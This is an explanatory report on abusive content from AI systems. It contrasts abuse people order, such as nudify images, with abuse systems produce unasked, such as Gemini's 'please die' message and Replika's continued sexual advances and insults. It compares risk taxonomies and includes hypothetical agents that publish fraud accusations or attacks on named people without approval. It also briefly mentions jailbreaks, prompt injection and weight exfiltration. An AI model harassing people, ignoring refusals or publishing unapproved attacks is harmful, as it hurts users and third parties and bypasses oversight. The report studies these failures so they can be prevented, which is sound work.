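# Abusive content produced by AI systems themselves, compared with human misuse of AI

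## Abusive content, AI systems and the people around them

AI systems that generate text, images, audio and video can generate abuse of real people. Often a person asks for it, but sometimes, as far as anyone can tell, no one does. Two cases from 2024 show the difference.

In June of that year, Molly Kelley of Minnesota discovered that someone she knew had used "nudification" software to make realistic, sexually explicit images and videos of her from family photos on social media, according to The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025). Such software turns an ordinary photograph into a pornographic one. The man had done the same to about 80 women, some of whom he had known for years, according to the Minnesota House's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, an account of committee testimony. One of them, Jessica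 Guistolise, told the committee that she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks.

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework on the problems of ageing adults. He said in CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI* that he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse. Vice reported that his last prompt was a true-or-false question about how many grandparents head households with children in them. Gemini addressed him as "human", called him "a waste of time and resources" and ended its reply by asking him to die. Google said in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that the reply broke its policies and that it had taken action against similar ones. Some forum users suspected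 that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot. He denied it, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether manipulation could produce such a reply. The exchange is unlikely to have been forged, since Google accepted the message as its model's output and *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, links to the conversation on Google's own site.

In Minnesota a person chose the victims and told the software what to produce, while in Michigan nobody is known to have chosen the victims or the content. Abuse that no one ordered may be a separate category of harm, with its own causes and remedies, or a familiar harm produced in a different way. The question matters more now that software agents carry out long series of actions for their users, because an agent can send or publish what it writes before anyone has read it.

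### What counts as abusive content

From here on, abusive content means text, images, audio or video that harasses, threatens, degrades, sexually exploits or defames someone. Researchers have no agreed definition. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in 18 datasets for training abuse detectors and found that they differ. In one dataset, "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while insults and humiliation are labelled "offensive language"; in others, "hate speech" covers all of these. The paper's own definition covers hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates individuals or groups. It excludes attacks on belief systems, countries and ideologies, on the ground that people can criticise an idea without harming anyone. Here too, content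 counts as abusive only if it targets people.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines abusive content more narrowly. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the heading "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" covers imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults who did not consent. Threats fall under a separate heading for dangerous, violent or hateful content. The Minnesota images and the Gemini message would therefore fall into different categories, although both attack an individual, so comparing them requires the wider definition.

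The five forms in that definition overlap. Harassment is unwanted conduct towards a person, often repeated, such as sexual messages that continue after a refusal. A threat announces harm, while degrading content belittles or humiliates. Sexual exploitation includes fake nudes, and defamation consists of false statements that damage a reputation. Any of them can be hard to spot from the wording alone. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguishes explicit from implicit abuse, and gives the example of writers who replaced ethnic slurs with the names of technology products. A filter for offensive words would miss these substitutions.

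Abusive content also differs in whom it is aimed at. The Gemini message was aimed at the user, as were many messages from Replika, a companion app whose chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that Replika sent people unsolicited sexual messages, sometimes repeatedly. The Minnesota images concerned third parties who were not using the software. Other content goes out to the public, such as the racist, sexist and antisemitic messages that Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted on Twitter in March 2016. One campaign can reach all three audiences. An Ohio man sent women AI-generated nude images of themselves, sent a pornographic video of one woman to her co-workers and posted other images on a website, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene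 material*).

The audience affects who can respond and how soon. Reddy saw the message at once, and his sister was with him. A third party may learn of the content late or never. The women in Minnesota told lawmakers they would not be able to find everywhere the images of them exist.

### Developer, operator, user and target

Four roles recur in these cases. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator configures an AI system and sets it running, for example by building an app on a developer's model. The user converses with the system or gives it a task. The target is the person the abusive content is about or addressed to.

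One person can fill two of these roles. Reddy was both the user of Gemini and the target of its message. In the Minnesota case the roles were separate, with the man as user and the women as targets. An organisation can also fill two roles. Google was Gemini's developer and operator because it trained the model and ran the service. Someone who installs an agent on a home computer and gives it tasks is both operator and user.

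Developers use a similar division in deciding whose instructions a model should follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith list three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Third parties are not principals, though the model should still give weight to their interests. A target who is not also a user therefore has no authority to instruct the system that produces the abuse.

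Legal and statistical work uses its own terms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of company disclosures, calls an organisation that provides or deploys a system an "AI actor" and anyone the system affects an "AI subject". In the Gemini case, the AI actor was Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the AI subject was the student. The study takes "provider" and "deployer" from the European Union's AI Act, under which a private user is not a deployer. "Operator" is broader in this respect because it includes the private owner of an agent. The study also cites earlier research on AI incidents, which found that the people harmed are often not the system's users.

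### How a language model produces text

A large language model, the kind of system behind Gemini, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

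NIST explains that models produce false statements because their outputs approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. The same process can produce hostile text, because the training data includes insults and threats that people wrote. If, hypothetically, one reply in a million were abusive, a service that generated a hundred million replies would produce about a hundred abusive ones. A developer can therefore call such a reply an anomaly and still expect more of them.

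Developers train the model further to change these probabilities, rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour they want so that a helpful answer becomes much more likely than an insult. Askell and Carlsmith say their document plays a crucial part in that process, but concede that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. They also warn that training on a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might start protecting itself at the user's expense in other settings.

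The operator adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and often hidden from the user. It may set a task, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. An agent's instructions may include a persona file, which describes in plain language the character and principles the agent should adopt. The model processes all of this as earlier text, which changes the probabilities of what follows. Many services also run filters. Google told CBS News that Gemini had filters against disrespectful, sexual, violent and dangerous content, but they did not stop the message to Reddy.

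Image generators use other methods to make pictures, but they also learn from data and respond to an input. Removing abusive images from the training data is not enough to prevent abusive output. NIST warns that capable models can synthesise intimate images of real people even after training on "clean" data.

### From chatbot to agent

An agent is an AI system, today usually built around a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code repository. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools, then writes out the step it has chosen, such as a search or a file edit. Ordinary software executes that step and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to choose the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent repeats this loop until the task is finished, it gets stuck or someone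 stops it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund from a hotel. The agent finds the booking and writes to the hotel, but a named manager refuses. The agent then looks for other ways to apply pressure, drafts a public review that accuses the manager of fraud, and posts it. It made the accusation several steps after the user's request, in response to an email the user may never have seen.

Human review means that a person reads and approves an output or action before it takes effect. The user can approve the whole plan at the start, each step before the software executes it, or only the steps that affect other people. Reading a log afterwards does not count. Ordinary chatbots allow a check of this kind without being designed to, because a user who wants to post an accusation drafted by a chatbot has to copy it first, and so has a chance to read it. This check does not protect users from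 abuse aimed at them, and it no longer protects third parties once an agent can post by itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An "operator" in that paper is a user who directs every action, but the word has a different meaning elsewhere in this report.

| Level | What the user does | Where the user can step in |
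|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs all of the agent's actions | At every action |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and carries out the work together with the agent | At any point, by editing the work or taking it over |
| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads | When the agent consults the user |
| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions | When the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
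| 5. Observer | Monitors activity logs | Only through an emergency off switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort to a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work. It adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Level 4 is the hardest to assess because the user's control depends on which actions trigger a request for approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it as requiring the user to intervene only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and posting an insulting comment rarely involves one. If an agent asks before it spends money but not before it publishes, its user cannot review posts before they appear. Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of keeping users from losing attention and giving meaningless approvals. At level 5 there is no review, and an off switch can prevent further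 posts but does not withdraw those already published.

### Two working labels

Directed abuse is abusive content that a person asked an AI system to produce, such as the Minnesota images. Unrequested abuse is abusive content that an AI system produces without anyone asking for it. On the available evidence, the Gemini message is an example. These working labels depend only on whether someone made a request, which may or may not mark a real division between kinds of harm. They require fewer assumptions than "misuse" and "misalignment", two common terms in AI safety that concern what a person intended or what a system knew. Studies of online abuse use "directed" differently, to describe abuse aimed at a particular target.

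Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, which analysed Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. They separated harmful behaviour that the chatbot initiated from harmful behaviour that the user initiated, because who starts an action bears on who is accountable for it. Some cases fit neither category neatly. Some users gave the chatbot imaginary guns and knives to see what would happen, and it responded with scenes of murder. They had invited violence without specifying any. Other users received sexual advances during roleplay and told the chatbot to stop, but it continued. The later messages count as unrequested because these users had withdrawn any earlier request.

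The request can also come from someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will later retrieve. If the instructions are to attack someone and the system complies, a person has requested the abuse, even though neither the user nor the operator knows about it. If an operator writes a system prompt that orders a chatbot to insult its users, the result is also directed abuse. A persona file that tells an agent to be combative is harder to classify, because it specifies a manner but no victim.

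## How existing classifications separate human misuse from harm by the AI system

Published classifications use criteria such as what the user or the developer intended, what the AI system "knew", or who first took a conversation in a harmful direction, rather than whether someone asked for the content. In simple cases, all of these criteria lead to the same classification. For example, a man who asks for a fake nude of a colleague intends the harm and starts the exchange. The criteria lead to different classifications when nobody asked for the abuse or when the company behind the system wanted it.

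Four classifications cover most of this subject, and each has a different purpose. Google DeepMind sorts risks so that developers can choose safeguards, while the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) indexes risks from other frameworks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses recorded incidents to explain how AI causes harm. Zhang and colleagues describe what the companion chatbot Replika did in conversation. The same case can therefore fall into different categories in two schemes without either being wrong.

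### Sorting by intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI at least as able as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a developer needs different defences against a hostile person than against a hostile AI system.

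In their scheme, misuse means that a user intentionally instructs an AI system to do something harmful, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the developer did not intend and the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

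Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes with the word "knowingly", which they chose for brevity and use in a "very expansive" sense. It covers a learned bias that the model applies by "instinct", and a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good, even if the model isn't hiding anything. A chatbot that had learned from hostile forum posts to belittle people could therefore count as misaligned, even if it had no plan to hurt anyone. Because the term is so broad, someone who has only the transcript of an abusive reply will rarely be able to tell misalignment from a mistake.

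Shah and colleagues call the four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to involve more than one. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers.

The remedy depends on how a harm is classified. Shah and colleagues' plan addresses misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for people seeking dangerous capabilities and restricting access. For misalignment, it calls for better oversight during training and for monitoring the finished system's access and actions as if it were an untrusted insider. The plan leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect testing, staged release and similar engineering practices to make severe ones very unlikely. They concede that they are confident partly because they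 count only events that significantly harm humanity as severe. A single cruel message falls far short of that, so their confidence is little evidence of how often ordinary testing will catch abuse.

In CSET's scheme, which also divides harms by intent, only people can have intent. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, identified six "mechanisms" by which the use of AI leads to harm, and tested them on a random sample of 200 incidents.

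Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, developers build a system for a harmful purpose. In AI misuse, a user or operator turns a system to harmful ends that its developers did not intend. Attacks on AI systems are cyberattacks that alter a system's behaviour or stop it working. They include "jailbreaks", which are prompts that users write to get round a model's safeguards.

The other three are unintentional. AI failures are errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failures of human oversight occur when a person should have caught a system's error and did not. In Britain, for example, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as possible cheating, and human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in an unsuitable setting. One example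 is the scheduling software that cut costs for Starbucks but left its staff with unpredictable hours.

Hoffmann gives chatbots' threats against users as examples of AI failure. Hoffmann's scheme has no mechanism for an AI system that intends harm, and such a system would presumably also count as a failure. Google DeepMind's scheme treats that possibility as one of its two main concerns, with the AI as the "adversary". The two schemes therefore classify a person's deliberate abuse the same way, but differ on what to call abuse that no person intended.

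Intent is also hard to establish from outside a company. Hoffmann describes it as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents through negligence to "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", and presumes that harm was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This presumption is reasonable for a researcher who cannot see companies' internal records, but it favours the companies because the evidence to rebut it is usually in those records.

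AI failures contributed to 89 incidents in the random sample. In another 48, Hoffmann could not determine whether the cause was harm by design or misuse, because outsiders can rarely see which model an app uses. For example, a fake nude may come from software built to make fake nudes or from a general image generator that a user has manipulated, and it may not be possible to tell which from the picture.

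### Risks that frameworks name

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It classifies each risk by its cause and, separately, by the area in which it does damage.

The causal classification has three parts, and each risk gets exactly one value in each.

| Part | Values |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human, if a person's decision or action causes the risk; AI, if a system's does; other, if it comes from interaction between the two or the framework leaves the cause unclear |
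| Intent | Intentional, if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal; unintentional, if it is an unexpected one; other, if the framework does not specify |
| Timing | Before deployment; after the system has been trained and deployed; other, if both or unspecified |

The definition of intent is unusual because it refers to goals and expected outcomes but not to a state of mind. An AI system's action can therefore count as "intentional" even if no one has decided whether the system has wishes. For example, if an agent attacked a critic to get its work accepted, the attack would be intentional as long as it was a means to that end and not a side effect. Under CSET's scheme, the same attack would be unintentional unless a person had wanted it.

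Slattery and colleagues found enough information to code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause. They attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and put 21% under "other". (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Each entry in the repository is a category or subcategory of risk listed in a framework, such as "privacy risks", rather than an event. A danger that ten frameworks list can appear ten times even if it has never harmed anyone, while a common harm that only one framework lists appears once. The 42% therefore shows how people who write risk frameworks attribute causes, and almost all of the frameworks date from after 2020. It is not evidence that AI systems cause 42% of AI harm, or that they cause more of it than people do.

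The split between human and AI causes explains little about any single risk. Slattery and colleagues describe it as a simplification, since many risks arise from human decisions and system behaviour together. They add that the frameworks they reviewed rarely explain how the two interact. For abusive content, this interaction is often the main thing to explain, as when an operator writes a combative persona file and the agent later picks a victim.

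### Abusive content in three subdomains

The repository's other classification has seven domains, which Slattery and colleagues divide into subdomains. No subdomain is dedicated to abusive content. Most such content falls into three subdomains, each in a different domain.

Subdomain 1.2, "exposure to toxic content", is in the discrimination and toxicity domain. It covers AI that exposes users to harmful or abusive material, such as hate speech, child sexual abuse material, profanity and pornography. The Gemini message fits here. Subdomain 4.3 is in the malicious actors domain and covers the use of AI to gain an advantage over others through fraud, scams, blackmail or manipulation. Its examples include "creating humiliating or sexual imagery", so the Minnesota images fit there. Subdomain 7.1, in the AI safety and failures domain, covers systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals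 or values. It would include an agent that attacked someone to achieve its goal.

The result is awkward because Slattery and colleagues intend the domains to sort risks by effect, but here they also sort by cause. Suppose two women find identical fake nudes of themselves online. A former partner ordered one image, and an agent made and posted the other on its own during a dispute. The women have suffered the same harm, yet the first image belongs in 4.3, while the second could go under 7.1 because of the agent's goal or under 1.2 because of what the image shows.

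Subdomain 1.2 comes closest to a general heading for abuse, but it refers to exposure of "users", and neither woman used the system. If the agent had published false accusations instead of an image, subdomain 3.1, on false or misleading information, could also apply.

To measure how much the frameworks cover abusive content, a reader has to search all of these subdomains and discard most of the results. Subdomain 4.3 also includes plagiarism and investment scams, and 1.2 includes swearing. A low count in any one subdomain is therefore weak evidence that framework writers have neglected the problem.

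### Who starts the harm

Zhang and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking at the order of events in a conversation. Their typology defines four chatbot roles using two dimensions, initiation and involvement. Initiation is whether the chatbot or the user introduces the harmful behaviour, and involvement is whether the chatbot takes part directly, by carrying it out or assisting, or indirectly, by encouraging or allowing it.

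| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot takes part indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out | Instigator: introduces the behaviour and encourages the user towards it or makes it seem normal |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: joins in, or supplies help and tools | Enabler: endorses the behaviour, makes light of it or lets it pass |

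Replika acted as a perpetrator when it told a user, without provocation, "You're a failure". It was an instigator when it walked into a roleplay scene with two beers and a bottle of cocaine. It was a facilitator when it replied "It would be my pleasure to help you" to a user who wanted to drink heavily, and an enabler when it answered "I love him too" to a user who praised Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS.

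Initiation here means starting the harm, not necessarily the roleplay. In one roleplay, the user began by falling to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting the user in the head and then describing a sexual assault on the corpse. Zhang and colleagues treat Replika as a perpetrator, although the user started the roleplay, because nothing in the user's opening move called for violence.

The cocaine scene is harder to classify. After Replika introduced the drugs, the user wrote that they had overdosed and died, and Replika took off the user's sunglasses and drove away. Assigning a single role to the whole exchange would ignore either that Replika introduced the drugs or that the user introduced the death.

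Zhang and colleagues link accountability to the system's role, holding that a system bears most responsibility as a perpetrator, which makes its developer answerable for its behaviour. When the system is an instigator, responsibility may shift to the design choices behind that behaviour. When it is a facilitator or enabler, the fault may lie in an organisation's failure to provide safeguards. The typology therefore supports holding a company responsible in all four cases, though for different reasons, but it barely covers the responsibility of a user who starts the harm.

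*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) later combined the four roles with seven kinds of harm in mental health counselling, such as gaslighting and blaming the client, to get 28 behaviours that a chatbot acting as counsellor might show. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), a newer collection of Replika conversations, counts a conversation as unsafe whether the chatbot starts something harmful or the user starts it and the chatbot follows along or escalates. Its labels record only the type of harm, not who started it. They suit a company that wants to detect harmful conversations, but researchers can't use them to tell whether the user asked for the abuse.

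### The Replika study

The typology comes from what was then the largest published analysis of harmful behaviour in companion-chatbot conversations. Zhang and colleagues presented the final version at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They downloaded everything publicly available from r/replika, a Reddit forum, for the six years to 14 March 2023. This included 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of conversations. They extracted the words with text-recognition software and used each message's position on the screen to identify whether Replika or the user had written it. Removing images without usable text left 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, each with the post in which the user had shared it.

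Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. They used the first 400 to revise a list of harmful behaviours drawn from earlier research on AI and on human relationships. With the next 400, they tested whether they applied the revised list consistently, and they split the remaining 1,200 between them. Each excerpt received one label, for its main harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the other 33,390 excerpts using a definition and an example of each behaviour.

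To measure consistency, Zhang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa between the two researchers was above 0.67 in every category. Between GPT-4o and the researchers it was 0.66 across the 2,000 excerpts, and a later check of 30 machine-labelled excerpts per category gave 0.75. These scores are acceptable by the usual conventions, but many individual labels could still be wrong.

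The analysis found harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3% of the total. The paper's breakdown adds up to only 10,314, and the shares of harmful excerpts below are based on that number.

| Type of harm | Behaviours included, with their shares of harmful excerpts | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
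| Relational transgression | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| Mis- or disinformation | False or misleading statements about the world or about the chatbot | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Self-inflicted harm | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
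| Privacy violations | Claims or hints of spying on someone or misusing their data | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Much of this is not abusive content in the sense used here. A chatbot that says the French Open is a golf tournament, or changes the subject when a user's daughter has been bullied, has not harassed or degraded anyone. Sexual misconduct and verbal abuse are the nearest matches, and together they account for 2,336 excerpts, or 6.6% of the collection. The match is still approximate, because sexual misconduct mainly means advances that the user had visibly rejected, but Zhang and colleagues also included sexual conversations involving minors and remarks that made light of unethical sexual practices.

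GPT-4o labelled excerpts by type of harm, and Zhang and colleagues give examples of the four roles without counting how often each occurs. The study therefore cannot show whether Replika started most of the harm or mostly went along with its users, which a comparison of directed and unrequested abuse would need to establish.

A later experiment, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), comes closer, though its researchers scripted the simulated users who talked to Replika. Of Replika's harmful replies, 65.8% came after the simulated user had stated a risky intention, and another 21.4% came after the user had disclosed a risk. The harm came mostly from supportive replies that mirrored what the user had said, including some that presented self-injury as an understandable way to cope. Zhang and colleagues would call that enabling. But the percentages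 depend on how often the simulated users voiced such intentions. A supportive reply to someone who plans to hurt themselves is also a different problem from an unprovoked insult.

### What posts from one forum cannot show

Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews article *AI companions pose risks to humans with over a dozen harmful behaviours*, reported that harassment and violence occurred in 34% of the interactions. The correct figure is about 10% of the excerpts, since 34% is the share among the excerpts that Zhang and colleagues had classed as harmful.

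The 10% figure also does not describe Replika conversations in general. People tend to post screenshots they find funny, touching or alarming, not uneventful chats, so the sample could overstate the rate of harm. It could also understate some kinds of harm if people who felt ashamed of a sexual exchange were less willing to share it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that contributors to the forum may differ from other users. Correcting for these biases would require data on the conversations that nobody posted.

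Cropping is a worse problem than selection for determining who started the harm, because the user chooses which part of the conversation to show. If a user spends twenty messages asking the chatbot to act cruel, and the screenshot begins with the insult that follows, the insult looks unprovoked. The accompanying post may explain what came before, but it gives only the user's account. Some members of the forum also tested the chatbot deliberately, as with the imaginary guns and knives. A study of complete conversation logs could settle these cases, but only the company could supply the logs.

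The machine labelling also appears to have inflated the total. People coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found 454 of them harmful, or 22.7%. The overall total of 10,371 harmful excerpts implies that GPT-4o labelled about 29.7% of the rest as harmful. Random sampling would very rarely produce a gap of that size. At the 22.7% rate, the whole collection would contain roughly 8,000 harmful excerpts.

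Ren and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,123 labelled conversations from the same forum and also found that the models often flagged harmless conversations as unsafe. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 86%, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to use it. The comparison probably overstates the models' accuracy a little, since the human annotator had seen their answers before settling the final labels.

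Finally, the data covers one product and stops in March 2023, before most of today's models existed, and it seldom shows how the messages affected the people who received them. It does establish that a widely used chatbot repeatedly produced sexual harassment and insults, and that users reported some of it as unwanted at the time. That finding does not depend on the percentages, and a separate study supports it. Researchers who searched more than 150,000 US reviews of Replika on Google's app store identified around 800 cases of sexual harassment, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. Like forum members, these reviewers select themselves, but they write for a different audience.

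### Four cases under the four schemes

Applying the definitions to the same cases shows most clearly how they differ. In the first case below, a user asks for a fake nude of a woman he knows. The second is the Gemini message. In the third, a companion chatbot keeps making sexual advances after the user has told it to stop. In the fourth, an agent publishes an attack on a named person without being told to. Two of the entries come from Hoffmann's examples, which place "nudify" apps under harm by design and chatbot threats under AI failures. The other entries follow from the definitions.

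| Case | Google DeepMind (Shah and colleagues) | MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | CSET (Hoffmann) | Replika typology (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered fake nude | Misuse, if the developer did not want such images; otherwise no clear place | Human, intentional, after deployment; subdomain 4.3 | Harm by design for a nudify app; misuse for a general image generator | Facilitator |
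| Gemini message | Mistake, or misalignment in the broad sense of "knowingly" | AI, unintentional, after deployment; subdomain 1.2 | AI failure | Perpetrator |
| Companion that keeps making advances | Misalignment or mistake, if the developer did not want the advances; otherwise no clear place | AI, intent unclear, after deployment; subdomain 1.2 | AI failure, unless the company intended the harm | Perpetrator |
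| Agent that attacks a named person | Misalignment, if the system "knew" that it was causing harm; otherwise an awkward fit with mistakes | AI or "other", intentional if the attack served a goal, after deployment; subdomain 7.1 or 1.2 | AI failure, possibly with a failure of human oversight | Perpetrator |

The classifications come closest to agreeing on nude images that a user asks an AI system to make. All of them attribute such an image to a person, and the remaining doubt is whether the developer shared the user's aim. Zhang and colleagues found no such case in their data, but they give an AI system that produces material for a cyberbully as an example of a facilitator.

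The three classifications agree that no person is known to have directed the harm in the Gemini message, but they describe the AI system's role differently. Under CSET's classification, the system malfunctioned. Under the Replika typology, it was a perpetrator. That word implies guilt when applied to people, but Zhang and colleagues assign the role based on who acted first and need no evidence about motives. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the answer depends on what the model "knew", which has not been established. These descriptions are compatible, because a model can malfunction from its developer's point of view, start the harm within the conversation, and do so because of a learned tendency that counts as knowledge in the broad sense. The labels mislead only when a reader uses one scheme's label to answer another scheme's question, for example by inferring from "perpetrator" that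 Gemini meant what it wrote.

The companion chatbot is hard to classify because some of these users had asked for a romantic or erotic scene before they refused. Under the Replika typology, the chatbot still started the harm, because the harm is ignoring the refusal. The MIT scheme requires a single value for the cause, so anyone using it must choose between the chatbot that made the advances and the company that sold erotic roleplay as a premium feature, or put the case under "other".

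Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. A single reply is short enough to fit this definition, but an agent that researches a person, drafts an article and publishes it has produced a long sequence. The definition therefore fits the agent's case poorly, even if the agent did not "know" about the damage.

CSET's category of failures of human oversight fits this case only partly, because Hoffmann's examples involve people who were supposed to check a system and did so badly, while an agent's operator may have arranged no check. The Replika typology assumes a conversation between two parties, but here the person harmed is a third party. Its distinction based on who started the harm still applies to the operator and the agent, but the operator may have given the instructions many steps before the harm and named no one in them.

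### When the developer or operator wanted the behaviour

Google DeepMind's four risk areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. Nudify apps, the clearest example of AI-generated abuse, fit none of them. The definitions of the first three cover only harm that the developer did not intend, and a company that builds a nudify app intends it to undress women in photographs. Under these definitions, a user who orders such an image is not misusing the app, and the software that produces it is neither misaligned nor making a mistake. Structural risk does not fit either, because one person, the user, could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

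This gap is understandable because Shah and colleagues write as a developer planning how to prevent harms it does not want, and a company that wants the harm will not adopt their plan. They also say that their areas are not exhaustive. But a lawmaker or victim who uses the scheme will find nothing in it about the companies that most need regulating. Hoffmann's "harm by design" covers these companies and suggests a legal ban on developing or deploying a system for an unacceptable purpose. Unlike better refusals and monitoring, a ban does not require a willing developer.

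The classification also depends on who counts as the developer, because many apps run on a model that another company trained. If that company forbids sexual images of real people and the app's maker gets round the ban, the app's maker is misusing the model and the case counts as misuse. If the company has no such rule, or released the model for anyone to alter, the classification is less certain. Two apps that produce the same picture in the same way can therefore be classified differently because their models come with different terms.

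Operators raise a similar difficulty. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse mentions users and developers but not operators. An operator who writes a system prompt telling a chatbot to humiliate customers is instructing the system, so in practice the scheme can treat that operator as a user. Whether the result is misuse then depends on what the developer wanted, even though the operator's intent is clear. Hoffmann handles the case more simply by explicitly including operators among those who can misuse a system.

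The hardest cases to classify are those where the developer intended the behaviour but not the harm. Replika's maker offered erotic roleplay to paying adults. Users who thought of the chatbot as a friend, some of them minors, then reported unwanted sexual advances. After an outcry, the company shut the feature down in early 2023 and restored it for selected users a month later. It plainly intended sexual content, but there is no evidence that it intended harassment. Whether Google DeepMind's scheme covers the advances therefore depends on what "the developer's intent" refers to. The scheme excludes them as partly intended if the phrase refers to sexual conversation, but includes them if it refers to the effect on people who had said no.

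The distinction between directed and unrequested abuse avoids this problem for the conversation itself, because the user had asked the chatbot to stop. It applies less clearly to the months before, when the company was training the chatbot. A company that trains a chatbot to flirt persistently has made harassment more likely, and may have had good reason to expect it, even if it never explicitly asked the chatbot to harass anyone.

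## Abuse that a person directs an AI system to produce

In directed abuse, a person chooses the target and asks for the content, and the AI system reduces the skill, time or money that person needs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making a fake nude into four steps: getting a tool, finding and uploading photographs of the target, generating the picture in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and a person could give up at any of them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots remove most of the technical work, because people can now request in ordinary language what once required expertise. An agent could also take over the remaining steps.

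The person directing the system usually wants to hurt the target, or at least wants something the target would refuse. But Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that adolescents often make explicit images of their peers without understanding the full consequences. Those images still count as directed abuse because someone asked for them.

### Forms, scale and targets

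Nobody has good overall figures on this abuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that most evidence on harmful AI-generated content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. Embarrassment and fear of further harm also keep people from reporting abuse.

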